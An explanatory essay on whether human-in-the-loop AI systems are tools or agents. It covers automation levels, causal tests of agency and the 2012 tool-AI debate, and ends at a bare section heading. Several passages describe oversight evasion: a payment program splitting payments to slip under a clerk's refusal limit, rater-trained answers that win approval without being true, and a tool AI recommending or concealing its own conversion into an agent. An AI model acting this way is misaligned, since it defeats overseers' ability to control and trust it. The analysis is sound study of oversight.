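# Humans in the loop: step towards AI agents, or supervised tool?

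## What the question means

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work only because people approve their proposals, answer questions they cannot settle, supply judgment, or do the physical work. Engineers usually call this having a "human in the loop". Some people see such a system as an early form of an autonomous AI agent, while others see it as a supervised tool. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

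In an accounts office, for example, a program reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and drafts the payments. A clerk looks at each draft and either releases it or sends it back. This is a hybrid system because its results depend on both a machine and a person while it runs. The clerk is in the loop because the system cannot go on until the clerk acts. If the office changes a setting so that each payment leaves after an hour unless the clerk stops it, the clerk is now on the loop. This means the system goes on by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

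Whether the program is a tool or an agent depends on how it arrives at the payments. If it lists the invoices falling due and leaves the clerk to choose among them, it is a tool, because it produces information or effects for a person who decides what to do with them. If it holds one payment back to avoid an overdraft and sends another early to earn a discount, it chooses actions for their expected results. That makes it an agent, at least on an informal definition, though formal definitions are stricter. Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. The payment program can therefore have a good deal of agency but little autonomy if the clerk has to approve every draft.

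The clerk's role is no easier to classify. Overseeing a system requires the power, knowledge and readiness to judge what it does and to change or stop it. A clerk who knows the suppliers, has time to check and may refuse a payment has all three. If the same clerk has to handle four hundred drafts a morning under a manager who counts delays, the clerk becomes a component, a part that performs a function set by the rest of the system. This can happen without any change to the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Even an attentive clerk may only check each draft against its invoice, without steering the system. Steering means changing a system's course because of where it is heading, for example by changing the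 rule after noticing that payments to one supplier creep up every month.

The office raises three questions that discussions of AI agents often run together:

- Where does the agent end? It might be the program, the program with the clerk, or the whole office including the manager who wrote the rules.
- Does the clerk make the whole more agentic or less? The clerk slows it down and can refuse, but can also telephone a supplier about an illegible invoice, which the program cannot.
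- When does the clerk oversee the system, and when does the clerk merely serve it?

The boundary question has no answer until someone picks a frame, meaning a boundary and a set of variables for describing the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Asking whether the car has a human in the loop is asking about several processes at once. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but for emergency braking can at most adjust the sensitivity beforehand.

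### Two meanings of "stepping stone"

People who call hybrids a stepping stone towards agents may mean that the hybrid leads to an agent later, or that the hybrid as a whole already is one. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. An office could keep its clerk for fifty years and count as an agent throughout. A hybrid that is not an agent could still produce records that somebody uses to build one.

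*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) states the "later" version outright, describing collaboration as a "bridge" to full autonomy. It lays out four stages: agents that only assist, agents that share decisions with people, agents that work alone in constrained settings under human review, and agents that work independently while people govern at the policy level. There are three candidates for what would drive the move from one stage to the next.

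Human oversight produces data, since every approval or refusal records what a competent person would do. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose routing all requests for human approval through one shared service, partly so that an organisation can study the pattern of decisions. They suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the machine can safely take such actions without approval, while frequent overrides point to a need for tighter constraints. But a tired reviewer also produces long runs of approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

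Trust works differently, because the machine need not learn anything from the clerk. People only have to become willing to give up control. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends reducing human intervention step by step as agents show consistent and predictable behaviour. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) turns this idea into a mechanism that tracks each skill separately. An agent needs evidence of competence at a skill and a recorded human authorisation to reach a higher tier, but a drop in quality demotes it automatically. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes building up confidence until "we can incrementally release the human". The same interviews include a defence case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so no record of reliability would be enough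 to remove the person.

Competition can put the clerk's job in danger without any learning or trust, if a rival without a clerk pays its bills faster, more cheaply and about as accurately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a formal counterpart, a model that compares the expected loss (roughly, how bad the errors are on average) of a person alone, a person advised by AI, and AI alone. When the person's information and the machine's overlap only mildly, the advised person has the lowest expected loss until AI capability passes a certain threshold, after which the machine alone does better. The cause is correlation neglect, in which people treat the machine's advice as independent of what they already know and so count the shared evidence twice. While the machine is weak, the information it adds outweighs this mistake, but once it is strong, the mistake does more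 harm than the person's own knowledge does good. Somebody who weighed the advice perfectly would never do worse than the machine, because they could always adopt its answer. The model's case for automation therefore depends on how people actually handle advice, and better training or better displays could in principle raise the threshold.

### Licklider's interim

The idea that partnership between people and computers is a passing phase goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines would do the routine work in between. When Licklider logged his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking"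 time went on preparing to think, through routine work such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs.

Licklider did not expect the symbiosis of people and computers to be permanent. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but predicted "a fairly long interim" of joint work before then. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In his division of labour, people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

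Licklider described symbiosis as an interim, which is a weaker claim than calling it a stepping stone. He didn't argue that the partnership would produce its successor. The theorem-proving and chess-playing programs he cited as early signs of machine thinking were a separate line of work, and symbiosis would serve until that work succeeded. He also distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", systems that "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". Their operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". This early description of a person as a component fits some payment clerks better than his analogy of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

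### Ten levels of automation

Engineers soon wanted finer gradations. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied underwater vehicles that a person controls from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot to do varied undersea work on its own, so the practical issue was how to divide control between operator and computer. Its ten-level scale became the standard reference. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and uses the accounts office as an example.

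| Level | What the computer does | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk reads the invoices and makes every payment |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The program lists all open invoices |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists those due this week |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes a payment, which the clerk makes by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It drafts a payment and sends it on release |
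| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment leaves after an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays, and the clerk can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It reports only payments that it rates as unusual |
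| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It pays, and the clerk has no part |

The clerk's role changes unevenly as the levels rise, and Baum and Laux locate a break between levels 5 and 6. They call the approval requirement at level 5 a gate and the veto window at level 6 a switch. At level 5 the clerk's contribution is "constitutive", meaning that the process yields no output without it. At level 6 it is "corrective", since the process runs by default and the clerk can only alter what it yields. When the clerk is away, good payments are therefore delayed at level 5, while bad payments go out on schedule at level 6.

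### Five roles for the user

The ten levels apply most naturally to a single decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) considers a whole task and the part the user plays in it. It describes five versions of an agent that differ only in the user's role. All five have the same model, tools and computer, and all receive the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

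A user acting as operator plans the work and asks the agent for pieces of it, such as search terms or a summary. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent, can edit its work and can take over at any point. A consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work. The consultant can ask for changes but may be unable to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or has reached a step that requires sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

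Since the program is identical in all five versions, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, but can only call a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. Giving it many tools and making it keep asking its user for feedback would raise its agency and lower its autonomy. Whoever governs the system can therefore limit either one. The accounts office, for example, can reduce the program's agency by taking away its ability to change bank details, or reduce its autonomy by adding a release button.

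An agent whose every payment must be released by a clerk is hard to place on this scale. Feng and colleagues write that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, yet they put the user's role as approver one step from the top. The payment agent would rank near the bottom if judged by how often it must stop for the clerk, and near the top if judged by who plans the work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they write that an agent that can do something risky after "a simple approval" poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. Their proposed test runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. That level alone would also not show whether the agent stopped because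 it was stuck or because its developers had built it to wait.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the two dimensions but argue that nobody can set them independently in regulated work. As a system gains autonomy, people get fewer chances to catch its errors, so its reach has to shrink to what it can do reliably alone. They add five levels of agency, from reasoning over text that the user supplies to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments. They call a system with great reach and little autonomy a "supertool", meaning that a person triggers each step and the machine carries it out. A clerk who orders each payment individually is using a supertool, but one who releases payments that the program chose is not, even though both press a button every time.

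### Who decides, and who oversees

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop. One of their examples of a human-in-the-loop system is a program that recommends videos. People correct it when it shows something unsuitable, and the program takes the corrections into account when it decides what to show. In their example of AI in the loop, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and a program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or reply that the acute pain matters more. The decision is the physician's, and the clinic could still treat patients without the program.

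The label affects how one should judge the system. Accuracy is a fair measure for the video program, but the clinic needs evidence about patients' health, which depends on what physicians do with the advice. One arrangement can also contain the other. Natarajan and colleagues regard spotting drug interactions as a job to automate, and the general diagnosis around it as one for a physician with AI support. Cheng and Cheng add that systems often begin with AI in the loop, and that authority to make decisions shifts to the machine as it gains the ability to act.

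Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" differently, requiring only that no output can occur without the person. They count a judge who consults a risk score before deciding on parole as a human in the loop. By the other test, the judge is a clear case of AI in the loop. Being necessary is different from being in charge, and the payment clerk can easily be one without the other. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields that used it for different jobs. In aviation the person prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the model. Users of AI agents now do all three at once, alongside their own work.

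Researchers disagree about whether having a human in the loop amounts to oversight. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a common form of oversight. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and intervene to reduce risk substantially, and that this role stands outside the chain of steps that produces the result. A clerk who must click "release" is, in that role, inside the chain. The same person may hold both roles, but the combination is awkward because the clerk then judges a process that includes the clerk's own clicks. Baum and Laux argue persuasively that the click alone does not prove oversight. Their definition is less helpful for telling which role a particular clerk is playing at a given time. That requires knowing what the clerk can see, how long each check takes and what happens after a refusal.

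Moving the clerk from gate to switch does not ensure effective oversight either. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, who typically remains responsible for abnormal conditions. A clerk who no longer handles ordinary payments gets less practice at recognising an unusual one. Some oversight also comes too late to change the case being reviewed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports on tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve later answers but not the one a student has already read. Where the person at the gate is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux recommend adding someone independent at another level to look for patterns across many decisions. In the accounts office,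 that would be an auditor who has never had to release payments and who checks a sample of those released.

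## A thermostat and its designer: formal tests for where an agent begins

The payment program in the accounts office looked like an agent because it timed its payments to avoid an overdraft and earn a discount. But a fixed rule, such as paying a certain supplier on the third of each month, could have produced the same payments if the third happened to be the best day. The payments alone would not show whether the program had chosen the date because of its effects. Formal definitions of agency are meant to distinguish the two cases by what the system would do if circumstances changed.

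*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes what it calls the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

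### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30 per cent, so it should go right.

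An experimenter can now change how the mouse's world works. If the cheese is usually on the left, with only a 0.1 probability of being on the right, the mouse does best by going left. Left is also best if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse reaches its intended square only a quarter of the time, because a mouse that heads away from the cheese will usually slip towards it. Under the definition, a mouse that switches direction in these experiments is an agent, and a clockwork mouse that always goes right is not.

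Kenton and colleagues draw this as a graph with two layers. In the lower layer, the mouse's choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer has a "mechanism" for each of these variables: the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese is placed. An arrow joins two mechanisms if changing the first changes the second while all the others stay fixed. Arrows run from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's rule. These arrows point the opposite way from those in the lower layer because the consequences of the choice shape the rule.

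Another experiment shows what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up, it no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The method therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake.

The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, so moving the cheese once, without warning, would not be a fair test. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse on the same squares many times, letting it adjust its rule from one trial to the next. Their proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism freely. The abstract in Kenton (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly describes a method that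 works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Why the thermostat needs its designer

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is too cold. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching the device on as the room gets colder, so on its own it fails the test. But if its designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is fixed and generally fails the test.

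Roman Leventov objected, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*, that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system together with its creation process as an agent. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, defended the idea in the comments on zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum. He said that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, much as a spinal reflex reflects the evolution that shaped it. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which can adapt without redesign or further evolution. Humans would qualify, but he called his thoughts on the category "half-developed".

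Everitt's distinction matters for hybrid systems. The designer is normally gone once the thermostat is running, so a thermostat and its designer can form an agent without being a hybrid. A householder who notices the cold, works out why and swaps the wires is part of a hybrid. The designer could only prepare the thermostat for changes they knew about in advance, whereas the householder can respond to a heater replaced years later.

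The time allowed for adaptation also affects the result. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur. They add that people can teach language models some things through the prompt. A model's behaviour may therefore adapt even while its parameters are frozen. If a user explains that the button marked "heat" now cools the room, the model may press a different button without retraining.

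### When a person can override the machine

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples has a kind of human in the loop. A machine makes a series of decisions, and a human can override each one before it takes effect. The method finds an arrow from the way the human overrides decisions to the machine's decision rule. The arrow means the machine has reason to adapt to the human, since ignoring its information about the overrides would generally lead to worse results by its own measure.

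In the accounts office, a program rewarded for sending payments might learn that the clerk stops anything above £5,000. It could then split a £9,000 payment into two that fall below the limit. The clerk's power to refuse would still affect the program's behaviour, but in a way that defeated the purpose of the refusal.

Kenton and colleagues model the human's override in this example as a chance variable, like the mouse's slip on the ice, rather than as an agent's decision. The example therefore shows how a machine can adapt to a person, but leaves open whether the person is directing the machine. To study that, a modeller would have to include the person's reasons for overriding and test whether the overrides change when those reasons do.

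Including the person as an agent creates a different difficulty. In another example, a human and a robot both try to satisfy the human's preferences, which the robot can only infer from what the human does. Because they share a goal, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues built the example with two agents, so they treat this result as an error and trace it to an assumption that the example violates. This is a problem for anyone studying hybrids, because the more completely a clerk and a program share a goal, the less useful the method is for telling them apart.

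### Four choices behind a verdict

All these results depend on what the modeller includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency does. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires a choice that the system does not determine.

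The first condition is individuality, which requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of the person or part of the world they act on. A thermostat's boundary is similarly unclear, since it could contain only the switch, or also the sensor and the heater.

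An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not. But Kenton and colleagues had already found that such judgements depend on which variables the model contains. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and it gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because somebody chose to produce that kind of thermometer.

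The third condition, normativity, requires a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as counting a goal only if assuming it helps to explain what the system does.

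Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour to what it experiences. The thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, following the same rule all year. This counts as adaptation if any change in output is enough, but not under the stricter standard Kenton and colleagues use, which requires the rule itself to change.

### Does this make the question empty?

If each condition depends on a choice, anyone could call the payment program a tool or an agent at will. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because such a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

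People can still check how well a model fits, because the choice of frame determines what the experiment tests but not its result. For example, a model of the thermostat as an agent that wants a warm room predicts that it will change its rule if the heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it. The thermostat doesn't change its rule, so the model is wrong for that boundary and period.

Speed offers a partial comparison. A passenger sitting on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both figures are correct, so speed depends on the frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and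 a formal proof of their claim to later work.

They also leave open how to choose a good frame, although they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a criterion. That alone would exclude many useless descriptions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as an agent if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally. Such a description is never wrong, but it predicts nothing, so they define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

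In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that combining variables into a coarser model would usually preserve whether any agency was present, but could change the number of agents. He had no results to support this. If he is right, using a coarser model of the accounts office is less likely to change whether we find an agent there than whether we identify the agent as the program or the whole office.

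Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that people should state their frame, but their argument is a much weaker reason to stop asking the question. For a hybrid, the statement should cover at least who is inside the boundary, how long the system has to adapt, what goal it supposedly has and which changes in behaviour count. Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, raised a harder problem in the same forum discussion. He said that it may be unclear what counts as a policy in a physical system, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the method relies on a prior division of the variables, but pointed to an appendix that derives one from a repeated game. In a separate exchange about whether the method is practical, he wrote that the work's main value is conceptual, because an experiment that people could run in principle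 helps to ground thinking about agency even if nobody can run it in practice.

### Functional agency

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the causal definition into a matter of degree. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
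- It has an outcome model, meaning that it represents how actions lead to results.
- It adapts when the relationship between actions and results changes, so as to maintain or improve its performance.

A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no outcome model of its own and cannot adapt, so Miehling and colleagues exclude it from functional agency. A robotic gripper qualifies because it models how force moves an object and can adjust its grip after a failure. Humans have the most functional agency of the three, since they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and can abandon a strategy. Functional agency concerns a system's freedom to choose its means and does not require it to choose its own goals, so a payment program could have a good deal of it while pursuing an objective that the manager set.

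Miehling and colleagues apply the idea to whole systems of people, AI agents and their surroundings. In their account, a person sets the initial task and, when necessary, clarifies it and approves actions. They argue that the whole can have more agency than its parts. For example, one AI agent may break a task into pieces and set a goal for a second agent. Each agent can choose only how to reach the goal it received, but together they also have some freedom over goals. As the chain of subgoals gets longer, the person's original instructions constrain each step less.

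This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from analogies with psychology, neuroscience and biology rather than from measurements of AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues limit the claim by proving that if none of the parts behind a decision ever changes its rule in response to changes elsewhere, the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent. The proof requires the description of the whole to keep all the detail about the decision's inputs, because otherwise a fixed rule could seem to adapt when only the mix of inputs had changed. Interaction may still amplify agency that the parts already have.

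Adding a person to a machine therefore does not automatically make the whole system more agentic. A person can imagine alternatives and change strategy, but these abilities help the system only if the person's judgement affects what it does.

### A clerk and a swapped payoff

The following example is hypothetical, including its numbers, and does not come from any of these works. A machine handles cases in which an office can take action A or action B. Action A earns £1 and B earns nothing. The machine always proposes A, and a clerk either approves the proposal or replaces it with B. One day the payoffs swap, so B earns £1 and A earns nothing.

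One clerk passes 95 per cent of proposals, whatever they are. Another reads them, passes all the good ones and overturns 90 per cent of the bad ones. The table compares these clerks with a machine that its developers have set to retrain automatically on the payoffs. It shows results for 100 cases before the swap and 100 after it, once any retraining has finished.

| Arrangement | Actions before | Actions after | Earnings before | Earnings after |
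|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine, clerk who passes 95% regardless | 95 A, 5 B | 95 A, 5 B | £95 | £5 |
| Fixed machine, clerk who reads | 100 A | 10 A, 90 B | £100 | £90 |
| Retrained machine, clerk who passes 95% regardless | 95 A, 5 B | 5 A, 95 B | £95 | £95 |
| Retrained machine, no clerk | 100 A | 100 B | £100 | £100 |

With the fixed machine and the inattentive clerk, the swap changes only the earnings. Neither part adapts, so the pair fails the causal test even though its human can refuse and sometimes does. With the clerk who reads, the pair adapts, and because the machine is the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the clerk. In this case, a person makes the whole more agentic by doing what people usually call oversight.

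The two clerks' approval rates before the swap would be misleading. The careful clerk approves everything, because every proposal is good, while the inattentive clerk refuses 5 per cent of proposals. The careful clerk's approval rate falls to 10 per cent only when the proposals turn bad.

An experimenter can find out who steers by holding one part fixed, swapping the payoffs and seeing whether the other part changes its behaviour. In the second arrangement, the clerk steers. In the third, the machine and its retraining process steer, and the clerk only adds errors. The office earns £5 more per hundred cases without this clerk. If retraining happened only when a manager noticed the falling earnings and ordered it, the manager would be steering too, and a boundary around the machine and the clerk would leave the manager out.

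The result changes again if the machine learns from the clerk's approvals instead of from the payoffs. This resembles actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design that Kenton and colleagues also analyse. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. When the effects of actions change, the critic responds directly and the actor only through the critic. Similarly, a machine that learns from the careful clerk would come to propose B after the swap, but one that learns from the inattentive clerk would have no incentive to, since the clerk would still approve A 95 per cent of the time.

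Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a simple actor-critic system can also be described accurately as one agent pursuing the reward. So "the critic guides the actor" and "the two form one agent" can both be correct, at different levels of detail. The proof does not cover a fallible clerk, but the same may hold for some pairs of clerks and machines. Whether larger groups of people form agents raises further questions about how they combine their decisions.

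The bare test does not measure how well a system adapts. A clerk who overturned 5 per cent of good proposals and 6 per cent of bad ones would technically make the pair respond to the swap, but the pair would still be nearly useless. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, partly by comparing its performance with and without a change. By that measure, the careful clerk's pair keeps £90 of its original £100, and the inattentive clerk's pair keeps £5 of its £95.

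The verdict also depends on what counts as the clerk's policy. Suppose a screen displays the current payoffs and the clerk always picks the action with the higher number. After the swap, the clerk's choices change but the rule stays the same. If the model includes the numbers on the screen as an input, the clerk is following a fixed policy, much like the thermostat reading the temperature. If the model leaves out the screen and includes the payoffs as part of how the world works, the clerk has adapted.

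The test also doesn't establish that the careful clerk is overseeing the system. The clerk might be a component that does the checking the manager assigned, with no authority to question the payoffs or shut the machine down. If B earned more because it cheated customers, this clerk would steer the office towards cheating 90 per cent of the time. The experiment might not detect an auditor who would halt all payments on discovering the fraud, because swapping two honest payoffs would give the auditor no reason to act.

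## Google Maps and its drivers: the proposal to keep AI a tool

The causal test depends on whether a system would adapt. An older, simpler proposal separates machines that carry out the actions they calculate from machines that show those actions to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected to the institute's assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would be an agent. He thought people could build it as a tool, like Google Maps.

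*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of this part of his critique, describes how Google Maps considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Tricking the driver would not improve any of the program's scores, because none of them depends on what the driver does next.

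### One calculation with two endings

Karnofsky reduced the difference between an agent and a tool to two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data available. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action itself, its probable results and which other actions scored well.

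Karnofsky had already sketched the tool as a short program in a published exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants, and selects the action with the best score. Its last line reports that action. If a programmer replaced "report" with "execute", the tool would become an agent, with the rest of the program unchanged.

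On this view, a system remains a tool if a person carries out its decisions. The payment program would qualify as long as a clerk released each payment, even though it chooses payments for their effects. But Karnofsky's second instruction also requires the tool to show the user what other options it considered and what would follow from its choice. Many approval screens don't meet this requirement because the clerk sees only one payment and a release button.

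Karnofsky had two reasons to expect AGI to take this form. First, practically all software could already run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top answers with their scores. Second, he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any of them, in which case programmers could leave out the execution.

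Some critics replied that a tool might have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend gathering more. People could later stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. His proposal therefore allowed the same gradual reduction in supervision that governance frameworks now recommend for agents.

### The trouble with explaining a plan

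Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the reply defends the institute's research priorities, but he also argued that reporting to the user sounds harmless and involves a hard problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player wants to know why, the full answer is a search through billions of move sequences, which nobody can read. The player can take the move on trust, or programmers can have the machine look for plans and explanations that people will understand, in which case it selects its output for its effect on a reader.

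Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

This example doesn't refute Karnofsky's design as he wrote it, because the machine in that design scores only actions, not its own reports. Google Maps displays good and bad routes in the same way. But a fixed display is enough only if users can judge what they see, as a driver can judge a line on a map. If a plan is too complicated to check, users must either take the report on trust or get one that the machine has shaped to influence them.

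The causal test can tell these two kinds of report apart. If readers began to react differently to a certain phrase, a fixed display would stay the same, while a system that picks words for their effect would switch to others. Chatbots are closer to the second kind, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since expanded) that raters easily fall for fluent but wrong answers. Training on such ratings rewards a report for winning approval, whether or not it is true.

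Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally leaves decisions to people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval. He wrote that people overlook such programs because they mainly notice software they interact with, and that in most cases human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. These are fair counterexamples to "practically all software", but they are narrow programs that engineers had tested thoroughly. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that people let software act only once they are very confident that it is safe, and a fuel controller fits that description better than an AGI would.

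Anyone choosing between a tool and an agent would want to know exactly what a person's approval achieves. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about this a lot but had not made much progress on "saying it precisely".

### Plans that include the planner

Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that turning a tool into an agent can take only a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best action and carries out each answer. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing much the same at work, first writing something that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

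Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is one of those resources, and for almost any goal, a plan that lets it act will beat one that doesn't. The recommendation need not be explicit. A complicated plan might copy the software into an agent as a side effect, or it might arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, in which case the tool and its users would already form an agent together.

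A commenter objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop would have no use for an agent that keeps going. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. The discussion did not settle how far the argument extends beyond toy examples.

Whether a tool would propose reducing human control depends largely on which plans it can consider. Google Maps chooses among routes, and no route includes handing over the car. But if an office asked a general planner how to pay its bills more cheaply, the planner might well recommend removing the release step, as a human consultant might, though somebody would still have to accept the recommendation. Armstrong added that the tool might hide this part of its plan, but only if its programmed preferences gave it a motive. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect pressure to reduce the person's role, but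 a weaker reason to expect deception.

### Drivers who only turn the wheel

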